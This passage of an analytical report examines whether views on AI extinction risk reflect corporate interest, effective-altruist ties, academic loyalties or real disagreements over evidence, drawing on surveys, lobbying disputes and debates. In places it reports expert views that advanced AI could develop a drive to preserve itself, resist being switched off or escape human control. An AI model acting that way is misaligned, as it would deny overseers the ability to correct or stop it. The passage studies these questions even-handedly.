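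Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) pointed out that evaluators under the draft would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that judges would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving it available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. Hashim judged that business interests had won out over safety, though he preferred the draft to the FRONTIER Act on some points,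 including company security and AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's first reply came from Anthony Cimino, who runs its federal lobbying. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer popular with rationalists, quotes it at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that the draft put a policy framework Anthropic had already published into legal language, and that the harm thresholds came from California law. He argued that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that officials need to stop a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with AI would be permanent. To him, the draft looked like a choice to put the business first.

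In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes. He said that he had not read the draft, that his staff should not have presented it as something resembling a complete bill, and that it overrode too much state law. But he denied that Anthropic asks for less in private than in public, and urged critics not to attribute every disagreement to corporate interest, though he granted that Anthropic is not free of bias. He argued that training and releasing models had taught the company how rules work in practice. For example, an agency with unlimited power to block models may become careless and approve too much, while one that must justify itself in court may be stricter.

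The draft fits neither theory of the profit motive well. A company trying to shut out rivals would probably have kept the licensing and made the audits expensive, and one trying to make people think AI was safe would not have written a procedure for stopping a model from killing dozens of people. The terms suggest a company that accepts the danger, or is at least willing to put it in writing, and wants to limit what the government can do about it. Amodei's argument about courts could be correct, but it is also the one that would suit a company best.

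His post makes promises that outsiders can check. He says Anthropic will support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve their successors, and limits on releases when safety requires them. He also says it will want federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. If the company backs a bill with these provisions when one has a real chance of passing, its public warnings will deserve more trust, since by then support could cost it a great deal.

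### Safety budgets and private talk

Safety spending is less useful for telling the theories apart, because both versions of the profit motive predict that companies will spend less on safety than their public warnings would justify. One well-known case fits that prediction. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

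A large safety budget wouldn't prove that a company is sincere, because some safety work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, also makes the model easier to sell. To judge sincerity, outsiders would need to know how much the company spends on work that delays a release or gives reasons to cancel one, and companies rarely publish that figure.

The two theories predict opposite gaps between what executives say in public and what they say to one another, so their private messages should be more revealing. Some of the best evidence comes from emails that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2015, before the company existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. Two years later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he feared Musk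 might end up with absolute control over human-level AI. Both men were worried in private years before they had a product to advertise, which counts against the theory that fear of AI began as marketing. Altman's email is weaker evidence than Sutskever's, because he was courting a wealthy backer already known for fearing AI.

The first theory predicts that staff will be more frightened of AI than their employers admit. Some have resigned or spoken out in ways that fit this prediction, but for years it was hard to know how many others would have done so, because the companies restricted what employees could say.

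### Rules about what staff may say

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned.

Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. He also said he had not known about the threat, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to carry it out. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise. Anthropic admitted that summer that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones. In 2025 California passed SB 53, an AI safety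 law that also protects employees of the leading developers when they report catastrophic risks.

Because of these terms, the silence of former staff is little evidence that things were going well inside OpenAI. Even if a hundred people left before 2024 and few of them complained, those who stood to lose most of their wealth by complaining might have stayed quiet whether or not things were going well. The terms also discouraged only criticism, since OpenAI did not threaten anybody's shares for making the company sound too safe.

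Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for research papers on "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before writing about subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. A manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper. The report came shortly after Timnit Gebru lost her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research and that she had resigned, while Gebru said that the company had fired her.

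In February 2021 Google told its researchers that it would revise its review process and add a questionnaire to help them judge a project's risks in advance. Google still controlled publication, however, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish studies, partly to stop competitors from benefiting.

The topics Google classed as sensitive were mostly harms AI already causes, which AI ethics studies, rather than human extinction. The review therefore shows that a company may soften research that embarrasses its current products, but not that it hides evidence of a coming catastrophe. A company could even benefit from discussing extinction, which is hypothetical, if that draws attention away from discrimination, for which someone could sue it today.

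### Anthropic's shares and effective altruism

Anthropic shares people and money with the safety movement, which makes it hard to treat the companies and the movement as opponents. Torres calls the company "basically an EA organization". Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, recounts how Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, then doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good. Jaan Tallinn led the first investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

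The flow of money may now reverse. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, worth $112 billion in total at the November price, which would leave them about $4 billion each on average. About half of the staff have joined a donation programme, and Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, with roughly $53 billion more from the company in matching donations. If 1% of the money the founders have pledged went to AI safety, it would be more than five times what Coefficient Giving has granted to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024.

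The filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Most employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. The founders would keep their power even if they gave the money away. They control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and Sataua calculates that each could donate 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the special share is used. That control might help them resist shareholders who want profit at the expense of safety. Baum thought the founders of Facebook and Google could do this if they chose to.

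Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that EA cannot lead the opposition to AI companies because it is entangled with them and too willing to let machines inherit the future. Williams says "humanists" should lead instead. The first charge is that EA has a conflict of interest. If the movement's next major donors are shareholders in an AI company, its charities have a stake in that company's success. A campaign that stopped the development of more powerful AI would also destroy much of the money the charities were hoping for.

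Pledging shares to charity does not remove this conflict, and for an altruist it might make it worse. A shareholder who has promised her shares to malaria charities can tell herself that every rise in the price will save lives. Because that motive is good, she is less likely to notice her bias than a selfish shareholder, who may suspect his own motives when he defends Anthropic. An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity acknowledged online that it was still a source of bias, though they thought their personal wealth mattered far less to them than the good or harm the company could do.

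The rules of Anthropic's donation programme could affect safety work without changing anyone's beliefs. The company adds up to three dollars for every dollar in shares that its longest-serving employees give, but only if the donation goes to a registered charity. An employee's $1 million can become $4 million for a research institute, while a group that lobbies for strict laws would get only the $1 million. Some effective altruists expect more of the new money to go to technical research that suits the companies than to campaigns against them.

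In EA's defense, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that Coefficient was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies' money cannot explain why EA took up the cause. Much of the new money may also go to causes other than AI safety. Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired many of the movement's donors, sees the money as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty.

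The response to the leaked bill is also evidence that the movement isn't afraid of Anthropic. Within three days, Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published one of the harshest attacks on the bill. But those critics wanted a stricter bill, whereas Williams complains that EA is in no position to stop the industry altogether. Coefficient also now invites outside donors who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, so Anthropic's employees could become an important source of its money.

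Owning shares in Anthropic gives people a reason to believe that the danger AI poses is manageable and that a careful company should keep building AI. It gives them little reason to deny the danger, since the company's own prospectus lists the risk to humanity. The financial tie is therefore more likely to affect what effective altruists want done about AI than what probability of catastrophe they report.

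## The case that academic loyalties sustain dismissal of AI catastrophe

Many of the people who accuse safety researchers and AI companies of bias work at universities, where they have careers, friendships and reputations of their own to protect. People who fear an AI catastrophe often accuse these critics of bias in return. They say that AI ethics scholars and some machine-learning professors first heard about the danger from internet forums, billionaires and technology executives, and rejected the idea because they disliked its sources. A scholar who changed her mind now would have to side with people her colleagues despise, so she has a motive to keep finding the arguments weak.

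The charge is aimed at academics who call the risk negligible or want people to stop talking about it. It doesn't fit academics in general. The median respondent in Katja Grace's survey of machine-learning researchers put the risk at about 5%, which is hardly a dismissal.

### Motives for dismissal

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says openly that he favors the safety side, makes the charge more carefully than most. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he observed that ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it, and he found the explanations they did give weak. He reasoned that they would give better ones if they had them, so he turned to psychological explanations for the dismissal, which he called speculative.

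Speakers on AI ethics often begin by joking that the Terminator films are outside the scope of their talk, and repeating the joke often enough may convince them that the whole subject is silly. Many also see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups, and a disaster that kills everyone is hard to fit into that picture. Häggström thinks safety advocates made things worse by emphasising the interests of people who might live thousands of years from now, instead of saying that everyone alive today is in danger.

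The political explanation would also predict that left-leaning academics dismiss the risk of nuclear war, which could kill people of every class too, but they usually don't. Häggström's starting point is also weak, because thin rebuttals are about as likely from an unpersuaded scholar as from a biased one. Someone who thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect catastrophe will feel little duty to write a careful refutation.

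Careers provide a more ordinary motive. A scholar who has spent ten years studying discrimination in hiring software competes with safety researchers for the attention of journalists, officials and some funders, and her subject looks less urgent if AI might kill everybody. She may also have grievances. Bristow and colleagues report that people who warned about algorithmic harms struggled for years to get attention or money, and that some suffered professionally for their warnings, often at companies that now invest heavily in safety researchers' concerns.

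Academic standards can also sustain this dismissal, even when nobody feels resentful. A researcher can publish on algorithmic bias by measuring how often a system already in use makes mistakes about different groups and showing who is harmed. Superintelligence doesn't exist, so nobody can test it this way, and a reviewer trained in this tradition may see a paper about it as speculation. A young scholar who privately worries about extinction would be wise to write about something else until she has a permanent job. Journals would then mostly publish work on observed harms, however large the future danger was.

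Machine-learning researchers who took AI catastrophe seriously would have to question their life's work. A professor who has spent thirty years improving neural networks would have to consider that she has helped build something that could kill her grandchildren. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has said he felt this kind of resistance before he became worried himself. The forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* illustrates similar pressures with invented characters. One, a young ethics researcher, hears two respected speakers tell a conference that AI is safe. Afraid of looking foolish, she skips her slides about extinction, then eases her conscience by deciding that the speakers must know better. The story is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

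### Who writes with whom

Loyalty to one's own field has more influence on people who rarely work outside it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. Only 609 of these (9.5%) matched terms from both lists and were classed as mixed, while the rest were classed as pure safety or pure ethics.

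They then linked co-authors among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were between two people from the same field, compared with roughly half if the pairing had been random. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%.

The split is less clean than it appears from these numbers, because 51% of the 4,564 regular authors in the data had used the vocabulary of both fields. The three percentages are consistent only if every author counted belongs to one of two groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

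Roytburg and Miller also argue that the two fields are connected mainly through a handful of people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58% of these chains. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration exists because a few prolific people connect everybody in the network. Their measure of distance is more informative. They found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

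Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between AI ethics and AI safety researchers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data cannot establish this, because people also choose co-authors for their skills. Heart surgeons and dermatologists, for example, seldom write papers together, but not out of hostility. Many of the papers classed as safety also deal with problems such as robustness, which a researcher can study without any opinion about extinction. Still, the separation means that an ethics scholar can easily form a view of safety researchers without ever having worked with one.

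### Who pays for AI ethics

Scholars who criticise the safety movement's donors usually have donors too. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future* announced in October 2025 that ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, would spend that sum over five years. Their listed priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and do not include extinction. Their examples of security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the programme's first grants in May 2026 included $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, and for Gebru's institute, DAIR.

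Spread evenly over five years, the $500 million comes to $100 million a year, similar in scale to Coefficient Giving's grants for work on advanced AI. Much of the foundations' money will go to schools, artists and journalists rather than ethics researchers. Even so, a scholar who depends on these foundations has the same kind of conflict of interest as a safety researcher who depends on Coefficient. If the scholar concluded that extinction was the more important problem, she might have to look for another funder.

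Technology companies have also paid many of the people who study AI's harms. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined the published records of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. It identified 33 who had written at least one recent paper on AI ethics or fairness and whose funding could be determined. Of these, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. Counting graduate funding and past work for the companies, including internships, as well raised the total to 32.

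Sixteen more professors had published too little about their funding to be classified. The share would be 39% if none of them had received direct company money and 71% if all of them had. Among all the AI professors with known funding, the share was also 58% (48 of 83), so the companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla looked only at computer scientists, leaving out the sociologists, lawyers and philosophers who also work on AI ethics.

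Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose research council spent most of its money on science unrelated to the health effects of smoking. They think professors who need grants will drift towards questions the companies like, such as how to define fairness mathematically, though they don't claim the companies intend to manipulate anyone. This is a reasonable worry about the study of present harms, but it does little to explain why an ethicist would dismiss the risk of extinction, since present harms are more awkward for the companies.

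Company money better explains complacency among machine-learning professors, who have the same reason as industry engineers to hope that the technology is safe. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of about 49,800 AI papers, found that company-funded work makes up a shrinking share of papers at the leading conferences but has a growing influence on what other researchers cite.

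### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most common academic complaint is that fear of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists. If the complaint is true, ethicists have a good reason, unrelated to loyalty, to object to safety research.

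Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

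The headlines about extinction modestly increased fear of extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential disaster.

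In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Are AI Safety and AI Ethics Memetic Rivals* describes a student survey that also counts against the claim that concern about extinction distracts from immediate harms. Students prompted to think about AI safety expressed more support for solving the problems that AI ethics studies.

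But the participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas newspapers and foundations have limited space and money to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The evidence from policy in late 2023, soon after extinction became front-page news, is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, however, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with extreme dangers and only one with matters such as fairness and human rights.

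Häggström points out that alarm about extinction could increase the total attention and money available for AI's problems. Suppose AI ethics receives 80% of a $100 million pool. If the alarm doubles the pool and cuts the field's share to 45%, ethics ends up with $90 million, which is $10 million more than before. Its scholars may still feel that they have lost, because a rival field has overtaken them. Häggström cites a preliminary tally showing that AI ethics gained attention and resources through the rest of 2023, but too much else was happening in AI that year to isolate the cause.

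In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda and colleagues question each causal step in the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For example, critics say that such talk creates hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the resulting race made people worry about extinction. They accept that executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. Academics who state the distraction claim as fact therefore claim more than the evidence shows, though many of them first made it in 2023, before anyone had tested it.

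### The scholars' own reasons

Academics who reject the focus on extinction give reasons that don't depend on disliking its proponents. Many say that bigger claims need stronger evidence. They complain that safety advocates put probabilities on events that have never happened, rely on a poor analogy with nuclear weapons, and seldom describe how AI would kill everyone. Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and colleagues (2023), in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, accept that AI could be involved in millions of deaths, for instance if a military built it into an automatic nuclear strike system. But they think such an accident is more likely with a flawed, fairly stupid system than with a superintelligent one, and that making today's AI reliable is also the best protection against disaster.

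Price replies that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on it, since people can't afford to prevent most of the disasters they can imagine.

Other scholars put present victims first as a matter of justice. A man who spends a night in jail because of a false face-recognition match has already suffered, so his claim doesn't depend on a forecast. Roytburg and Miller use "deferred justice" for the worry that people like him will have to wait until researchers have dealt with hypothetical dangers. Some ethicists add that wealthy technologists fear extinction because it is one of the few harms from AI likely to reach them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the argument to poorer countries and cites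 misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models.

Scholars also distrust forecasts that are useful to powerful companies. Bristow and colleagues write that a supposedly world-ending product attracts investors and recruits, and that politicians who are busy with superintelligence may neglect copyright, surveillance and underpaid workers. *AI and the falling sky* adds that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates about ethics. These are sound reasons to give little weight to what an executive says about extinction, but not to think extinction less likely.

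### More than two camps

Those who allege academic loyalty assume that there are two sides to be loyal to. Some ethicists reject the usual description of a "schism" between ethics and safety. In a 2023 post that OODA Loop reprinted, the linguist Emily Bender called that description ahistorical because a schism implies a group that was once united.

Bristow and colleagues object to the two-camp picture for a different reason. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether anyone can measure intelligence with a number, whether companies should release their models for anyone to download, and whether competition makes the course of AI development inevitable, and a person's opinion on one of these questions is a poor guide to their opinions on the others. Security specialists, open-source programmers, investors and people in poorer countries often fit neither stereotype,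 and both the political left and the political right are divided over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously. Bristow and colleagues fear that the stereotypes could become self-fulfilling if people start choosing their opinions to match a side.

Alliances over AI risk shift with the question. In a public debate in June 2023, the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued alongside Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that AI poses no existential risk. Häggström counts LeCun among the "accelerationists", who fear that regulation will hold AI back, and thinks ethicists and safety researchers should unite against them. Torres, by contrast, groups safety researchers with accelerationists in the TESCREAL bundle.

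Some research also spans the supposed divide between concern about AI's present harms and concern about extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today could worsen other threats to humanity's survival, so a scholar could study present harms because she fears extinction. The two concerns can also lead to the same policy. In TIME, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan (2023) recommended independent audits of AI companies. Such audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system escaping human control.

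## The case that the disagreement is about evidence and method

One view is that informed people would disagree widely about AI risk even if nothing distorted their judgement, because the question is hard and the evidence is thin. Accusations of bias usually assume that they would agree. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, so people can't estimate the risk from how often it has happened. They have to rely on analogies, trends, experiments on today's systems and abstract arguments, and sensible people trust these to different degrees.

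The choice of analogy alone can produce an enormous gap. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates how likely something is to happen next time from how often it has happened before:

chance next time = (times it happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

Suppose an economist thinks of AI as the latest of 100 inventions that people feared, none of which wiped out humanity. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance that AI will do so at 1/102, or about 1%. A biologist thinks of AI as a more capable species arriving among less capable ones. He counts ten such arrivals in natural history, six of which wiped out the resident species, and gets 7/12, or 58%. Both counted honestly and used the same formula, but it provides no way to choose between their comparisons.

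People also disagree about which side has the burden of proof. A scientist reviewing a drug trial assumes the drug does nothing until the data show otherwise, while an engineer inspecting a bridge assumes it could fall until the calculations show otherwise. Each habit works well in its own field. With AI, the scientist's habit leads people to set the danger aside until somebody demonstrates it, and the engineer's leads them to take it seriously until somebody rules it out.

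The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives a sceptic's reasons of this kind. He doubts the speed and scale of the change that believers predict, though not its direction. He starts with a low prior for the idea that AI will soon automate its own development and transform the world within a few years, because changes that large and fast rarely happen. But he knows of no decisive argument against the idea, and he accepts that the trends favour it. For example, the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024.

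### What podcast guests disagree about

If the dispute is about evidence, people's arguments should differ more on what will happen and how things work than on what they care about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested this on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose long interviews have featured many of the best-known people on each side. They used almost all of the first 493 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026.

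Two AI language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition. They also added premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left unsaid.

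The models then paired every optimistic argument about extinction with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs. They labeled the conclusions contradictory in 82% of the pairs. For each contradiction, they listed the conflicting premises and labeled a conflict a "root" if it didn't depend on any other.

Yann LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. LeCun argued that superintelligence will arrive gradually, so engineers can add safeguards as they go, as they did with jet engines, which they made safe over decades without a general theory of safety. He also argued that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run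 for a century or more without a single bug, while rewriting itself.

Neither of the two men thinks extinction would be acceptable. The models found seven points on which they disagree, three of them fundamental. These three are whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could keep bad ones under control, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second try. The other four, including the dispute over comparisons to jet engines and perpetual motion, depend on whether progress is gradual.

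Across all the pairs that disagreed about extinction, causal claims and forecasts accounted for two-thirds of the root disagreements, well above their share of the premises:

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Differences over definitions account for the small remainder of the disagreement. The eight-week debate in 2023 between worried and sceptical forecasters also suggested that they differed more in worldview than in morals.

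Some of this pattern comes from how Koçak and colleagues set up the comparison. Their baseline was that each kind of premise would cause disagreement in proportion to how often speakers used it. But many facts in an argument only give background. Yampolskiy's premise that perpetual motion is impossible counts as a fact, but no guest would dispute it. The labels are also uncertain. The two models placed a clash at exactly the same point in the two arguments only 60% of the time, though when they found the same clash, they agreed on its type in 85% of cases. Two doctoral students checked how well the models had extracted arguments from the summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but they did not check how the models had classified the clashes.

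The five categories also have no obvious place for a dispute about method. On the podcast, Marc Andreessen argued that claims about extinction make no testable predictions and so are closer to religion than science. Like many academic sceptics, he was objecting to the kind of reasoning behind the claims. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. In the few cases they settled by hand, they classified disputes about evidence as disputes about values. The podcast also leans towards science and technology, so scholars who object to the focus on extinction on grounds of justice may have had less chance to appear.

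Even a complete account of the arguments wouldn't show why people find them convincing, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about motives. The tobacco companies' dispute with cancer researchers was also about cause and effect, not values, yet money explained much of what the companies said. LeCun worked for Meta when he gave his interview, and Yampolskiy has built a career on AI safety, so a critic could find a motive for each man's premises. The podcast study therefore counts against the idea that optimists and pessimists want different things, but it doesn't rule out bias on either side.

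### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute over extinction as whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can foresee or a process that can surprise them. The two clusters of experts in Field's survey divide in much the same way. Those who saw AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that the risks were overstated, while the others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. These beliefs support one another logically, since a tool without goals has no reason to resist being switched off, although such clusters can also look tribal.

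The clusters do not disagree on every question. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. He asked the participating experts about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and pursue other common sub-goals. This is a basic concept among AI safety researchers, but 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Experts who knew more about the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated. The pattern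 was similar for "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew little about it, 41% thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

Learning these ideas may make people more worried, but worry also leads people to read about AI safety. Someone who expects no danger has little reason to learn the field's vocabulary. Similarly, people who know a lot about astrology are more likely to believe in it, but few would conclude that everyone else needs to study it.

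A person's job could also explain both the knowledge and the worry. Safety researchers learn the terms at work, and many chose the work because they were already worried. They made up only 9.3% of Field's sample, and the averages he reports for them are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing with that statement was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. A few very worried safety researchers could produce much of a correlation that weak, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

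Field also ran a small experiment to test whether reading about the subject changes people's views. He gave each participant one of four short readings, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and afterwards. Their views barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, because a few pages can't replace years of reading and only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each reading.

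The sample was also far from random. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded his survey. The most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could draw the opposite conclusion about ignorance, that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work.

### Where two groups of opponents locate their differences

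In April 2025, two teams published influential and very different accounts of the future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described AI systems taking over AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without escaping human control.

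That July, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for a strong disagreement about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November, the two teams published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that independent auditors should regularly examine leading AI systems, and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that an AI built within the next decade that could do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper, would not be a normal technology.

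They disagree about how such a system might come about and whether people could control it. Kokotajlo's team expects progress to speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a system this capable could not be built in a laboratory alone, because it would need feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace. They also think that other controls can do much to manage AI even if alignment fails, whereas Kokotajlo's team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. These are forecasts and causal claims, like most of the root disagreements on the podcast.

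Such a long list of agreements is hard to explain by loyalty alone. If Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected the other team's forecasts because they disliked the forecasters, they would have had little reason to endorse so many of that team's worries about alignment. However, people who volunteer to write a statement with their opponents are probably less partisan than most.

The teams disagree about which questions divide them. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats self-improving AI as central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in their original essay because they think the obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the AI system, where better design can't remove them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complain that Alexander's reply mostly talks past them. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people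 at forecasting events such as elections, and he answered that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. But they had argued that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, so they thought his point about evolution didn't address their argument.

Because the teams expect different things to matter, the same event can leave both teams' views unchanged. Both thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Results in mathematics have already contradicted that forecast. Dan Williams recounts that in 2026 AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view. They predict slow effects on society even if AI's abilities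 grow fast, so they would consider such a breakthrough about as likely if they are right as if they are wrong.

When Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing, some people saw signs of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Narayanan disagreed, pointing out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need human engineers and the pace of new releases has risen only moderately. Each side can also cite Kokotajlo's forecasting record. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI's progress up to 2026 that was remarkably accurate about the technology, but he has conceded that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong.

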